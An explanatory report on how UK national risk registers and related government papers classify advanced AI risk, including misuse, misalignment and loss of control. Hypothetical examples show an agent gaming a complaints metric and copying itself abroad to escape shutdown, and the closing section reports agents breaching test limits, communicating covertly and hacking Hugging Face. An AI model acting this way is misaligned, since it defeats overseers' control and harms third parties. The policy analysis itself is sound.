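# How national risk registers classify advanced AI risks

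## What is a national risk register, and how does a risk get onto one?

A national risk register is a government's list of the most serious risks to the country, usually with a score for how likely each one is and how much harm it would do. Typical entries include floods, pandemics, power cuts and terrorist attacks. Some governments call it a national risk assessment. Civil servants, emergency services and businesses use it when deciding what to prepare for.

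Advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems (UK documents call them frontier AI), is a recent candidate for national risk registers and fits them awkwardly. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked the UK government whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied for the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of the UK government, that the 2025 register already referred to AI as a "chronic risk". Understanding that reply requires knowing how a register works. The UK is a convenient example because its government publishes the scoring scales along with the scores.

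### The public register and the classified assessment

The UK has had a public register since 2008. The UK government published the current edition, the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), on 14 July 2026. It is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment, which central government and local emergency planners use. According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the public register has 95 entries, made up of 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios.

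By the government's account, the public register matches the classified assessment fairly closely. *About the National Risk Register*, the Cabinet Office's introduction to the 2023 edition, describes that edition as the first to share the structure, content and method of the classified assessment. Officials withheld highly sensitive information in a small number of cases, for national security or commercial reasons. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025 edition* (2025) plots the most sensitive risks in groups, each at the average of its members' scores, so readers see one point for all cyber attacks on infrastructure and cannot work out the separate scores. The 2026 guide adds that some highly sensitive areas do not appear at all, or not as individual entries. A risk's absence from the public list is therefore decent evidence, but not proof, that the classified assessment lacks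 it too.

The register is a planning tool. *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026), the Cabinet Office's press release for the new edition, stresses that the register does not predict future events. It is written for professionals: emergency planners, businesses (especially those that run power, water and other critical infrastructure), voluntary organisations, and academics who can challenge the assessments. The government advises householders on a separate website.

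Much of the planning happens locally. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 requires the main local responders, such as councils and the emergency services, to assess the risk of emergencies from time to time. The London Borough of Hillingdon's *Multi Agency Community Risk Register* is one result of that duty. England has 38 local resilience forums, which are partnerships of emergency services, councils and health providers. Each forum writes a register for its own area, and its priorities depend on local hazards, such as storm surges on the coast or a nearby chemical works.

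The UK's register does not try to list every risk. According to the 2025 edition, the assessment aims for a range of risks that represents the wider risk landscape and gives planners a basis for dealing with common consequences. These are effects that many risks share, such as mass casualties, contaminated land or the loss of essential services, and the government builds general capabilities to deal with them whatever the cause. For example, a hospital without electricity needs a generator whether a storm or a hacker cut the supply. A government may therefore leave a danger off the list because it thinks the danger harmless or remote, or because other entries already cover the effects.

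### Owners, scenarios and challenge

Officials gather candidate risks by consulting experts in government, universities, industry and partner agencies. A risk qualifies for the public register only if it could do substantial damage to safety, security or critical systems at a national level.

Recent events help a risk get onto the list. The 2026 edition has seven new entries, including "digital resilience failure", which builds on the global IT outage of July 2024, and a cyber attack on water infrastructure, which follows reported attacks on that sector. The government also dropped the disruption of Russian gas supplies from the list because the UK now relies on them less. The list also includes risks without a precedent, such as a nuclear miscalculation between other countries.

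Each risk has an owner. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026) describes a system of lead government departments, in which the department with day-to-day responsibility for a subject identifies the serious risks in it, assesses their likelihood and impact, and makes sure that response and recovery plans exist.

The owner scores a specific scenario because a broad risk such as flooding has no single likelihood. Small floods happen every year, and enormous ones hardly ever do. The owner uses a reasonable worst-case scenario, which the 2025 register defines as "the worst plausible manifestation of that particular risk" after highly unlikely variations are excluded. Experts help write the scenario, and the published entry also lists its main assumptions, its variations, the capabilities a response would need and the likely course of recovery. If two versions of a risk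 would do very different damage or need different plans, each gets its own scenario, which is why coastal, river and surface-water flooding appear separately.

Two careful departments could follow the same definition and end up with quite different degrees of pessimism, because they have to judge what counts as "reasonable". For foot and mouth disease in cattle and sheep, the scenario in the 2025 register assumes the slaughter of about 1.9 million animals on more than 2,900 premises. That is far worse than the most recent outbreak, in 2007, but much milder than the 2001 outbreak, which led to the slaughter of more than 6 million animals. The scenario is milder on the grounds that controls on moving livestock have improved since 2001. Other scenarios make no such allowance for countermeasures; the pandemic entry, discussed below, assumes that none of them succeed in slowing the disease.

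Panels of outside technical and scientific experts, each under an independent chair, then review the result. They look for gaps, point out uncertain evidence, and help to resolve inconsistencies between departments' impact scores. The 2026 guide gives avoiding groupthink as one reason for the panels. The full assessment that officials finished in autumn 2022 drew on 25,000 pieces of data.

In January 2021 the Cabinet Office commissioned the Royal Academy of Engineering to review the version of the method in use since 2019. The Academy later advised, in *Building resilience*, that decisions should rest on impact and preparedness, with less attention to likelihood, and that the timetable for reviewing a risk should depend on how sensitive the risk is to changes in technology and society. Likelihood is still one axis of the published chart, but official practice is now close to the second recommendation.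 The classified assessment used to appear every two years, and since the 2025 edition officials have reassessed risks on a rolling basis.

### The scales

The UK calls that chart the risk matrix. It is a five-by-five grid with likelihood along the bottom and impact up the side. The bands below come from the 2025 register, which gives deaths and economic cost as examples of how it scores impact.

| Score | Chance of the scenario occurring at least once | Impact label | Deaths | Economic cost |
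|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% | Minor | 1–8 | millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited | 9–40 | tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate | 41–200 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant | 201–1,000 | billions |
| 5 | over 25% | Catastrophic | more than 1,000 | tens of billions |

The highest likelihood score, 5, covers any chance above one in four. The threshold is this low because, according to the register, all the risks it assesses are relatively unlikely. Each likelihood band starts five times higher than the one before it. The bands for deaths rise by about the same factor and those for financial cost by ten, so one step along either axis of the matrix is a large change.

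For accidents, natural hazards and other risks that nobody intends, the owner uses data, modelling and expert analysis to estimate the chance that the scenario will happen at least once in the next five years. For malicious risks, such as terrorism and cyber attacks, the period is two years, because these threats change more quickly. For these risks, assessors consider the attackers' intent, their capability and the vulnerability of their targets, and combine the three into one percentage. To do so they use the PHIA (Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment) yardstick, the intelligence profession's standard scale of verbal probabilities. On that scale, any probability up to 5% is a "remote chance", which covers likelihood scores 1, 2 and 3, so only the percentage distinguishes them.

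The government puts both kinds of risk on the same matrix so that planners can compare them, but the scores are only partly comparable because they cover different periods. A 10% chance scores 4 whether it is measured over two years or five. If the danger is constant from year to year, that is about 5% a year in the first case and about 2% a year in the second.

Impact is harder to boil down to a number. Owners assess it along seven dimensions:

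- human welfare, which includes deaths, injuries, illness and evacuation
- behaviour, such as public outrage or changes in what people do
- essential services, from transport and health care to food, water and energy
- the economy
- the environment
- security, including the police, the armed forces and the courts
- international relations and international order

Each dimension gets a score from 0 to 5, based on the scope, scale and duration of the harm, and the seven scores then yield a single figure. The official accounts of that last step differ slightly, and neither gives a formula. In the 2025 register the scores "are then combined", while in the 2026 guide the overall impact is "driven by the most severe consequences" across the seven dimensions. The two may be compatible, but the difference would matter for a risk that is extreme on one dimension and mild on the other six, which would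 score much lower under an average than under a maximum. A risk can get the top impact score for reasons other than a large death toll. In 2026 the government raised the impact score for the failure of water infrastructure to 5, citing new analysis of the effects on essential services.

Each score has a confidence rating, which reflects the quality of the evidence, the assumptions behind the analysis and outside factors that might change the result. On each risk's page, lines extending from the plotted point show the uncertainty.

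### Placing a pandemic on the matrix

The pandemic entry illustrates this process, which begins with choosing a scenario. Before 2023 the scenario was an influenza-like illness, on the assumption that a plan for influenza would work for most diseases that spread through the air. After COVID-19 the government adopted a more generic scenario. It is still a respiratory disease, because experts think a respiratory pathogen is the most likely cause of the next pandemic, but the entry lists other possibilities as variations, including a new coronavirus and a new sexually transmitted infection.

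In the scenario in the Cabinet Office's *Pandemic*, the official online entry, half of the population falls ill over the course of the outbreak. About 1.34 million people, or 4% of those who fall ill, need hospital care, which implies some 33.5 million cases. Of those who fall ill, 2.5% die, which gives the entry's figure of up to 840,000 deaths. The emergency lasts at least nine months. The scenario does not assume that people change their behaviour or that government measures reduce transmission.

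For impact, the scenario passes the threshold for the top band many times over: the band for deaths begins just above 1,000, and 840,000 is more than 800 times that. The other dimensions point the same way, since the entry expects every sector to suffer and recovery in health care, education and the economy to take years. The impact score is 5, "catastrophic". (A disaster a hundredth of the size would get the same score for deaths, because the scale has no sixth step.)

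A pandemic counts as non-malicious, so its likelihood is assessed over five years. The 2026 guide puts the chance at 5–25%, which scores 4 and works out to about 1–6% a year if spread evenly. The pandemic therefore goes in the fourth column of the top row. In the 2026 edition, the failure of water infrastructure is in the same box, and no risk is closer to the corner where both scores are 5.

The entry then lists things to have ready: disease surveillance, contact tracing that can expand quickly, stocks of protective equipment, and plans for managing excess deaths. This list is probably the most useful part for a planner, and most of it would still apply even if the estimate of likelihood were badly wrong.

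### Acute and chronic risks

Everything on the matrix is what the UK calls an acute risk. The 2026 guide defines acute risks as "discrete, time bound events that require a sudden emergency response", such as a major fire, a flood or a terrorist attack. It defines chronic risks as "continuous, long term challenges that gradually erode the economy, security, or way of life", such as climate change, resistance to antibiotics and similar drugs, and the evolving impact of AI.

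The 2020 edition was the last to include chronic risks. The Cabinet Office explained that it removed them because the register's users wanted a document about events they might have to respond to. The 2025 edition adds that chronic problems are systemic and enduring, and that estimates of probability and impact work less well for them. The UK government now covers them separately in its *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), which groups 26 medium- to long-term risks under seven themes.

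For government, the main difference between acute and chronic risks is the kind of response they need. An acute risk may call for an emergency operation, whereas ministers respond to a chronic one by changing policy and strategy. Chronic risks "generally, but not always" unfold over a longer period, according to the 2025 register. One event can need both kinds of response, and the register's pandemic entry includes a "chronic stage" after the first nine months.

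The two kinds of risk also worsen each other. Climate change makes floods and wildfires more frequent and severe, and a pandemic would kill more people if antibiotics no longer worked against the bacterial infections that follow the virus. The 2026 guide therefore requires risk owners to show, at every update, how chronic risks such as AI appear in acute events and make them worse.

### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

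"AI risk" is too broad a label to be of much use in reading these documents. Three terms help to narrow it.

Misuse is harm that people do with an AI system as their tool. For example, a criminal gang might have an AI system write software that locks up a hospital's computers. The system does what the gang wants, and the intent to harm is entirely human. The UK's method for malicious risks suits such cases quite well because an analyst can assess the attacker's intent and capability. The 2026 guide describes misuse when it warns that AI can automate cyber attacks and put them within reach of less skilled attackers.

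An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. For example, a company might tell an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, to reduce the number of open customer complaints, and the agent might close them without solving anything. A manager who notices can still switch the agent off and reopen the complaints.

Loss of control occurs when AI systems act outside human control and control is hard or impossible to regain. For example, the agent at the same company might copy itself to computers in several countries. It would then keep running after the manager shut down the original, and nobody would be able to find all the copies.

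Misalignment can lead to loss of control, but most small cases will not. Misuse can also lead there, for instance if someone deliberately releases a self-copying system they cannot call back. A government that has prepared for criminals with AI tools may therefore not have considered a system that no one is directing.

### Two questions for every country

National documents differ in format, scoring and vocabulary, so comparing their scores directly would mean little. Two simpler questions apply to all of them.

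The first is where the document places AI. AI may be a standalone entry, with its own scenario and usually its own score. It may be a chronic risk, meaning a long-term problem that the country handles through policy, though the name for this category varies. It may be an amplifier, mentioned only because it makes other listed risks more likely or worse, as when a register describes how AI speeds up cyber attacks. Or it may be absent. More than one of these can apply to a country, because some governments use several documents and treat AI differently in each, and a single document can list AI as a chronic risk and also describe its effects on other entries.

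The second question is whether the document mentions AI systems acting outside human control, in whatever terms. A general remark that AI brings risks does not count, and neither does a passage on deepfakes or AI-assisted hacking, which is about misuse. One sentence in a paper on long-term trends would be enough, though it commits a government to far less than an entry with an owner, a worst-case scenario and a place on the matrix.

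The answers can vary independently. For example, a country could give AI its own entry but cover only disinformation in it, leaving out control of AI systems.

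## Where has the UK placed AI in its published registers?

The UK government has mentioned AI in every edition of its public register since 2023 but has never given it a scored entry. It classes AI as a chronic risk and assesses it in a separate document, first published in 2025. It also describes AI as an amplifier, mainly of cyber attacks. Most of the examples officials give are of misuse. The closest reference to loss of control seems to be a warning in the 2025 document that AI may outpace the measures meant to keep it safe.

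### From the 2020 register to the 2025 register

Press reports described the 2023 register as the first to mention AI. The 2020 edition was the last to include chronic risks among its entries, so if the reports were right, the government introduced AI as a chronic risk just as it stopped scoring such risks.

In the UK government's *National Risk Register 2023 edition* (2023), chronic risks take up three pages at the end of the chapter on method, after the matrix. Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, also mentioned AI in the UK government's foreword to that edition, as a source of both opportunities and risks. None of the 89 scored risks was about AI. Professional Security, a trade magazine, listed the nine themes that the government used to group them:

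- terrorism
- cyber
- state threats
- geographic and diplomatic risks
- accidents and systems failures
- natural and environmental hazards
- human, animal and plant health
- societal risks
- conflict and instability

Most of these themes group risks by cause, and AI could be a cause under several of them. A hostile government's use of AI to attack a power grid would belong under state threats or cyber. A fault in an AI system that schedules trains would be an accident. A flood of fake news reports would probably count as societal. A government that sorts risks this way can cover much of what AI might do without an entry called "AI", but it has no obvious place for a harm that starts with the AI system itself.

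The January 2025 edition kept the same arrangement, again with 89 risks. It listed AI among the drivers of chronic risk, with effects that span "chronic and acute risks". The government thus accepted that AI could play a part in emergencies, although it still had no emergency scenario for AI. Jarvis cited this reference in February 2026, when a member of Parliament asked about loss of control.

### The Chronic Risks Analysis

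The government's longest published treatment of AI as a national risk is in the *Chronic risks analysis* (July 2025), which the Cabinet Office wrote with the Government Office for Science. The analysis covers 26 risks, including AI under the title "Impacts from use and capability of artificial intelligence (AI)".

The UK government put that entry in the technology and cyber security theme, next to entries on cyber threats, reliance on digital platforms and the dominance of global technology companies. Other subjects that people often discuss as AI issues have entries elsewhere in the document. Disinformation is a societal risk, skills shortages are an economic one, and engineering biology (the design of organisms for practical use) comes under biosecurity. A reader interested in deepfakes or AI-designed pathogens would therefore have to look beyond the AI entry.

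Unlike the register's method, this one does not give risks a likelihood band or a place on a matrix. It had three stages. The first was a literature review, and officials and academics were asked to challenge its interpretation of the evidence. The second used existing government scenarios, or workshops where none existed, to describe how each risk might develop. The third mapped which chronic and acute risks were most likely to affect each other.

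This helps with a subject like AI, because nobody has to defend a percentage that the evidence cannot support, but the result does not rank the risks. A minister with money for one more programme could not learn from the document whether AI is a bigger problem than antimicrobial resistance, or even whether the government thinks it is.

The AI entry is four pages long. It contains a definition, the current evidence, the country's vulnerabilities, examples of mitigations, and possible futures in the short and longer term. It also links AI to acute risks, including cyber attacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks. Both are deliberate acts, and one of the register's CBRN entries has the top impact score.

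The warning that AI may outpace safety measures is more general and can be read in more than one way. If safeguards lag behind, a chatbot might give a poisoner useful instructions, which would be misuse, or a company might be unable to correct or switch off an AI agent, which would be loss of control. The entry does not describe a system acting outside human control, so readers have to infer the second case. Under either reading, a planner would also need to know what the system is doing, how far it has spread, who notices, and what anyone can still do about it.

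According to the chapter on method, the mitigations throughout the document are examples of past or current government activities or policies, and they "may not represent current government policy". A measure listed in the AI entry is therefore weak evidence that a department is carrying it out now.

### Room for unlikely scenarios

The *Chronic risks analysis* also contains instructions for a workshop in which businesses and other organisations combine several chronic risks and ask how the combination would affect them. In the UK government's worked example, criminals use AI to design ransomware, software that locks up a victim's computers until the victim pays, and attacks become more frequent and severe. Firms try to hire more people to defend their networks, but too few people have the skills, so many firms remain exposed.

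Participants then work out the consequences of their scenario, and the consequences of those, for each period from one year ahead to 20 years and beyond. Next they sort possible responses into changes that would reduce the impact, changes that would help them cope with it, opportunities to take, activities to continue and activities to close down. Finally, they choose the three most important responses and ask stakeholders for feedback on them.

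This example is also about misuse, but the method would allow stranger scenarios. The instructions warn against overly utopian or dystopian discussions and suggest asking about the upside or downside of a situation. But they also recommend starting with an exercise in which the group rejects nothing as too improbable, and tell participants not to limit themselves to what seems likely or acceptable. The register's reasonable worst-case scenarios, by contrast, leave out highly unlikely variations from the start. An organisation could use these instructions to think through loss of control, but they do not require it to.

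The *Chronic risks analysis* counts 26 risks but has entries for only 25. The missing entry is for end-to-end encryption, which hides messages from everyone except the sender and the recipient. The government explains in a note that encryption is "a rapidly evolving risk" and that officials are still reviewing the analysis. AI is evolving rapidly too, but the government published an entry on it, so it evidently thought, at least in mid-2025, that it had something settled enough to publish.

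Pat McFadden, the minister who introduced the document, called it a snapshot in time and promised a new analysis before the end of the current Parliament, which can last until 2029. Officials reassess the acute risks on a rolling basis, so the scores for floods and power cuts change as new evidence comes in. Because AI is classed as chronic, its entry could go unrevised for about four years, which is strange for one of the fastest-moving subjects on either list.

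### The new entries of July 2026

The government counts 8 linked scenarios in the 2026 register in addition to the 87 standalone risks. These are probably alternative versions of listed risks. In the matrix in the UK government's guide, five risks have lettered versions, such as 53a, 53b and 53c for the three kinds of flooding, and there are eight versions beyond the first of each risk.

The guide and the press between them name eight new risks:

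- a cyber attack on data infrastructure
- national disruption to data infrastructure
- a cyber attack on water infrastructure
- a cyber attack on police systems
- digital resilience failure
- interference in the democratic process
- significant disruption to the criminal justice system
- accidental damage to the national gas transmission network

Yet Defence Online (2026), a trade publication, reports seven additions. The guide also lists seven, but it omits the attack on police systems, which Defence Online includes. *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), an article from the BCI, a professional body for business continuity, reports that the register grew from 89 risks to 95, which is consistent with seven additions and the removal of Russian gas supplies.

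The police and criminal justice entries are probably separate risks. Evidence published by the UK Parliament describes a cyber attack on the police as a new risk in the classified assessment, with its own number, R98, that was not yet in the public version. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* then reports a separate scenario for it in the 2026 register. If all eight risks are new, the total of 95 can still be correct if the government removed or merged one more old entry without drawing attention to it, which is probably what happened.

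The discrepancy does not matter for AI, because none of the eight is an AI entry. The 2025 edition had no AI entry either, so AI still has no scenario of its own.

Several of the new entries still bear on AI. Of these, digital resilience failure comes closest to a harmful technological failure that nobody intended. It draws on the July 2024 outage, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the scenario includes the shutdown of communications, emergency services, transport, border control, financial systems and broadcasting, and the widespread failure of smartphones and other smart devices. The magazine gives a likelihood from 1% to more than 25% and an impact from moderate to catastrophic. These are presumably uncertainty ranges, because the guide's matrix shows a single point at 5–25% likelihood and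 "significant" impact.

A malfunctioning AI system could cause an outage like this, and much of the planning would still apply, because hospitals and banks would need ways to work without their usual computers whatever the cause. But the scenario is about technology that stops working. If an AI system were outside human control, people would also need a way to stop it, which a plan for restoring services would not provide.

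The water entry contains a phrase that could mislead someone searching for loss of control. In the scenario, a human attacker installs destructive software on the systems that run a water company's equipment, and the company loses "visibility and control" of them. The scenario is serious, since repairs could take several months, but it doesn't involve an AI system pursuing its own aims.

The entry on democratic interference probably has the strongest connection to AI after the cyber entries. It covers attacks on election infrastructure, harassment of candidates and voters, leaks of hacked information, foreign interference in any of these, and the deterioration of the online information space. AI could make this deterioration considerably worse because it can produce convincing fake video and audio cheaply. That effect would then appear in the assessment of an election risk.

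### How much can a reader see of AI as an amplifier?

In its 2026 guide, the UK government says it continues to monitor how "current and emerging AI capabilities" affect the risks in the register. The only example it gives is the automation of cyber attacks.

Assessors would account for AI tools by raising their estimate of the attackers' capability, and therefore of the likelihood of an attack. The published score may not change, though, because each score covers a wide band of likelihoods. Suppose assessors put the chance of a cyber attack at 8% over two years, and AI doubles it to 16%. Both figures fall in the 5–25% band, which scores 4. The chance would have to more than triple from 8% before the score reached 5.

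Grouping risks also hides information about each one. In 2026, as in 2025, the government seems to have plotted the cyber attacks on infrastructure at a single averaged point. The guide refers to cyber attacks by a single number, 11, and its matrix places them at 5–25% and "moderate". Infosecurity Magazine reports the same scores for all three of the new cyber attacks, on data infrastructure, water and the police. Three such different attacks are unlikely to have earned identical scores separately, so the scores probably belong to the group. If so, an increase in the risk from one attack would be diluted by averaging it with the others.

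An unchanged public score is poor evidence that AI has left a risk unchanged, and a higher score would not by itself show that AI was responsible. Even where a public score hasn't changed, officials may well have revised their classified figures because of AI.

Risk owners must show how chronic risks worsen acute ones, which ought to make up for some of this. The duty applies to every risk in the register, so the owner of the pandemic entry should consider whether AI could help someone make a pathogen, and the owner of the power cuts entry how far the grid depends on automated systems.

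The obligation may be fairly new, or at least newly firm. In March 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the UK could withstand several crises at once. Jarvis (2026), in *National Security*, replied that policy makers "are encouraged" to identify linked risks during every update. By July, under the guide, risk owners "must also evidence" the connections with chronic risks. The two statements are not fully comparable, since linked risks need not be chronic, and one statement is a minister's written answer while the other is from a technical manual. Still, a risk owner with little time would treat an obligation differently from encouragement.

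Most of what the owners produce is not public. Apart from the cyber example, the UK government's guide does not explain how AI worsens any particular risk. It describes twelve groups of risks as the most significant that the country faces, but does not mention AI in any of those descriptions or in its six "spotlight" risks, which include pandemics, terrorism and threats from hostile states. The state threats page warns of disinformation and the malign use of social media but does not mention AI, which makes both cheaper.

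The guide also has a table of priorities for local areas across England, from wildfires in the Peak District to the safety of visiting ships in Hampshire. The table lists cyber security for a few areas and increasing reliance on technology for Thames Valley, but it does not list AI for any area. It is only illustrative, and the guide is a short introduction, so these omissions deserve limited weight. But the government wrote the guide for newcomers, and they would come away thinking of AI as something that helps hackers.

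### How ministers described AI when the register appeared

Darren Jones, the chief secretary to the prime minister, introduced the new register in Parliament. In the remarks Defence Online quotes, he described AI in a single sentence as both a new way for criminals to carry out cyber attacks and a huge opportunity for the economy and security.

The Cabinet Office's progress report on its Resilience Action Plan, published the same day, takes a wider view and describes "large, overlapping risks" from AI and other new technology to the economy, jobs and social trust. Its examples are cyber attacks on business supply chains, which it says are rising sharply, and deepfakes, which it says are spreading false news faster than ever. All of this is listed under longer-term challenges, even though both examples are already happening. The passage does not mention AI systems acting outside human control.

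Two days later, the House of Lords National Resilience Committee questioned Angela Eagle, the security minister. Baroness Northover asked how the government was dealing with cyber risk "enhanced by AI", including its effects on public trust and the catastrophic risks that could follow from an attack. The answer is in the committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2026), a transcript that neither side had yet had the chance to correct.

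Eagle separated disinformation, which she treated as a social media issue, from cyber attacks. She told the committee that the number of nationally significant cyber incidents had more than doubled in the past year, and that the National Cyber Security Centre had handled 200 of them. Most of her answer was about getting businesses to take basic precautions. Roger Hargreaves, the senior official beside her, listed these as firewalls, secure settings, access limits, malware protection and regular updates. AI came up only once, when Eagle said that the AI Security Institute, a government body, was dealing with "the Anthropic AI threat". She did not elaborate, but in context she presumably meant what attackers could do with models made by Anthropic, an American AI company.

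The emphasis on basics is defensible. A firewall that stops a skilled criminal may also stop an unskilled one with an AI assistant, and Hargreaves pointed out that many businesses have not taken even these steps. The emphasis also fits the government's practice of planning for common consequences. But it assumes that AI changes the number and quality of attacks, while a person remains behind each one. Neither the committee nor the witnesses raised any other possibility.

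Businesses seem more worried about AI than the register's structure would suggest. In research reported by the BCI, business continuity specialists named cyber security, climate risks and the role of AI as their most concerning challenges over the next five to ten years. Only 3.4% named a pandemic or other disease as a top concern, although the register places a pandemic in its most severe box. The BCI takes this as a sign that organisations are underestimating a danger the government has identified, and notes that only just over 40% of them consult national or industry registers.

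The 2026 register contains no AI scenario for a company to test its plans against. A company worried about AI can instead use the register's entry for something AI might disrupt, such as its data centre or water supply, and plan for that loss. It can also use the *Chronic risks analysis* to write its own scenario.

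## Does the UK government assess loss of control anywhere else?

It does, in a separate AI Risk Register. The minister who cited AI's chronic status in February 2026 also said that this register includes loss-of-control scenarios. The government appears never to have published it, so outsiders cannot tell what the scenarios are or how worrying officials find them. Ministers have become much more open about loss of control since the summer of 2026, when AI agents under test reached real computer systems they were not meant to access. Ministers have begun to plan for such incidents but do not seem to have said how this planning relates to either register.

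### The written answer of February 2026

Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, asked the question about loss of control. Jarvis did not answer yes or no. He wrote that officials keep every risk in the register under review so that its scenarios are the most suitable ones for emergency planning. In practice the answer was no, since the new National Risk Register came out less than five months later without an AI entry. Jarvis also named two other places where the government deals with AI: the *Chronic risks analysis* and the AI Risk Register kept by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which he said covers "the full spectrum of AI risks that could impact the UK".

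Still, the reply shows that at least one team in government had written scenarios about loss of control. The omission of loss of control from the public register was therefore probably deliberate.

DSIT itself was less forthcoming. Two questions submitted to it on the same day covered how it defined loss of control, whether other departments shared the definition, and what mechanisms coordinated preparation across government. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister there, gave both questions the same answer, word for word, on 5 March 2026. He wrote that many experts take the possibility seriously, and that the AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, was studying the capabilities that could help AI evade human control and the tendency of models to take misaligned actions. He also mentioned the Alignment Project, which provides up to £27 million for research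 on making AI systems behave as intended. He did not define loss of control or name any coordination mechanism.

Asked in a third question what assessment the government had made of the risks from advanced AI, Narayan cited AISI's work and the National Security Strategy. He did not mention the AI Risk Register in any of the three answers, although Jarvis had pointed to it eight days earlier and it belonged to Narayan's own department. This may mean little, because ministers often reuse standard paragraphs. But if the register were central to the government's preparations, it would have been the obvious thing to cite.

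Without a definition of loss of control, two departments preparing for it could disagree about whether it has already happened. Suppose an AI agent breaks into another company's servers and its operators shut it down three days later. A department that counts any escape from supervision would call this loss of control, while one that requires control to be hard or impossible to regain might not.

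### An unpublished register

DSIT set up a team called the Central AI Risk Function (CAIRF) in autumn 2023 and introduced the register that year. Feryal Clark, a minister in the department, told Parliament in September 2024 that the register identifies individual AI risks to national security, the economy and society. Jarvis's description in 2026 also included defence.

The set-up resembles the one behind the National Risk Register. Saqib Bhatti, answering for DSIT in February 2024, said that CAIRF owns and manages the AI register, assesses and monitors the risks in it, and identifies an owner in government for each one. DSIT took responsibility for measures that involved several departments. CAIRF may also learn from the government's own use of AI, because the Government Digital Service encourages departments in its *AI Risk Management Toolkit* to keep a central log of AI risks and share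 it with CAIRF.

The government originally planned to publish the register. In early 2024 an MP asked how many risks it contained. The department gave no number in its answer, which the website Parallel Parliament reproduces, but said it had committed to publishing the register and that publication "will commence from Spring 2024". After the government changed that July, a member of the House of Lords asked in December whether the new ministers would go ahead with the register. Lord Vallance, the science minister, repeated the standard description of it and added only that the government was considering how best to engage the public on AI risks. He did not renew the promise to publish, which seems to have lapsed without an announcement.

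Secrecy is only a partial explanation, because the government already publishes a version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment and could do the same for AI. Officials may have good reasons not to. For example, the scenarios might help an attacker or draw on information that AI companies shared in confidence. But ministers have not given these reasons in their answers.

It is also unclear whether the AI register has scores. Clark said that it helps the government reduce the "impact and likelihood" of the risks. These are the two axes of the national risk matrix, so officials probably estimate both in some form. The ministers' answers do not describe a scale, a period over which likelihood is measured or a rule for choosing scenarios. They also do not indicate how detailed a loss-of-control scenario in the register would be.

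It is also unclear which department now owns the AI Risk Register. On 22 July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT and divided its responsibilities among three other departments. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the official summary of the reorganisation, says that AI strategy and AISI move to the Cabinet Office but does not mention CAIRF or the AI Risk Register. The register most likely moved with AI strategy. If so, the Cabinet Office now holds both the national register and the AI one, which should make it easier for officials to turn a scenario from one into an entry in the other.

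### What the classified assessment might contain

The classified National Security Risk Assessment could also contain a loss-of-control scenario, just as it contained one for a cyber attack on the police before that scenario became public. Jarvis's answer is weak evidence either way. He could have said that officials had assessed loss of control as a national emergency and did not, but a minister would be unlikely to reveal a classified entry in a written answer.

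In October 2025 the head of MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, spoke publicly about the potential risks of autonomous AI. When a member of the House of Lords asked for the government's view of his remarks, Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, replied that the misuse of AI or loss of control over it "poses serious risks", and that the Home Office was working with the intelligence community. This makes a classified assessment of some kind more likely, but it doesn't show whether anyone wrote a reasonable worst-case scenario or put it on the matrix.

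### Discussion papers and foresight scenarios

The government has discussed loss of control in published papers since October 2023, when it issued a discussion paper on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI shortly before the international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The paper describes two ways people could lose control. They might increasingly hand over important decisions to AI systems, or the systems might act to gain influence and escape human control. The government noted that experts disagreed about how likely either was. In an annex, the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, described several scenarios for 2030.

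The paper is now mainly of historical interest, because the AI systems of 2023 could do very little on their own. But it shows that an official publication had discussed the idea around the time DSIT began its register. A more recent briefing from the House of Lords Library, which informs members of the Lords and does not speak for the government, was similarly cautious. It reported that experts had identified theoretical pathways to loss of control, and that the likelihood and impact remained uncertain.

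The 2025 National Security Strategy, by contrast, seems to focus mostly on what AI can do for the country's security. In Narayan's summary, it commits the government to building a national security agenda for AI and other frontier technologies, which will support the UK's AI-enabled defence and security capabilities. The summary does not mention the government's concern about AI systems escaping control.

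In June 2026 the Government Office for Science published five scenarios for AI in 2030. They are an exercise in foresight, the practice of imagining several futures to test present plans against them. They are not forecasts or government policy.

The National Risk Register uses the word "scenario" in a much narrower sense than foresight writers do. Foresight writers typically choose a few large uncertainties, such as how fast AI improves and how widely businesses adopt it, and describe the different worlds that could result. Policy makers then ask which of their plans would still work in each world. The scenarios in a set are alternatives, so at most one can come true in full. The writers do not usually give probabilities, and no department is responsible for preparing for any particular scenario.

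A register entry is about an event, whereas a foresight scenario might describe a 2030 in which most companies depend on AI agents that hardly anyone understands. The scenario would give officials a starting point for an entry, but most of the work would remain. They would have to pick something that could go wrong in that world, such as an agent that disables card payments across the country for ten days, then score that event and find it an owner.

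### After the incidents of summer 2026

Until recently, ministers tended to present loss of control as a concern held by others. Narayan's remark in March 2026 about what many experts think closely resembled a sentence from an answer he gave in December 2025. This way of presenting it changed after several AI agents took real-world actions that their operators had not intended.

In the best-known case, in July 2026, agents belonging to the AI company OpenAI got past the limits of a test, communicated through an unsanctioned message board and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan, by then the minister for AI. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what the incident implied for the UK's safety framework, whether companies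 had to report such events, and whether voluntary commitments from AI developers were still enough.

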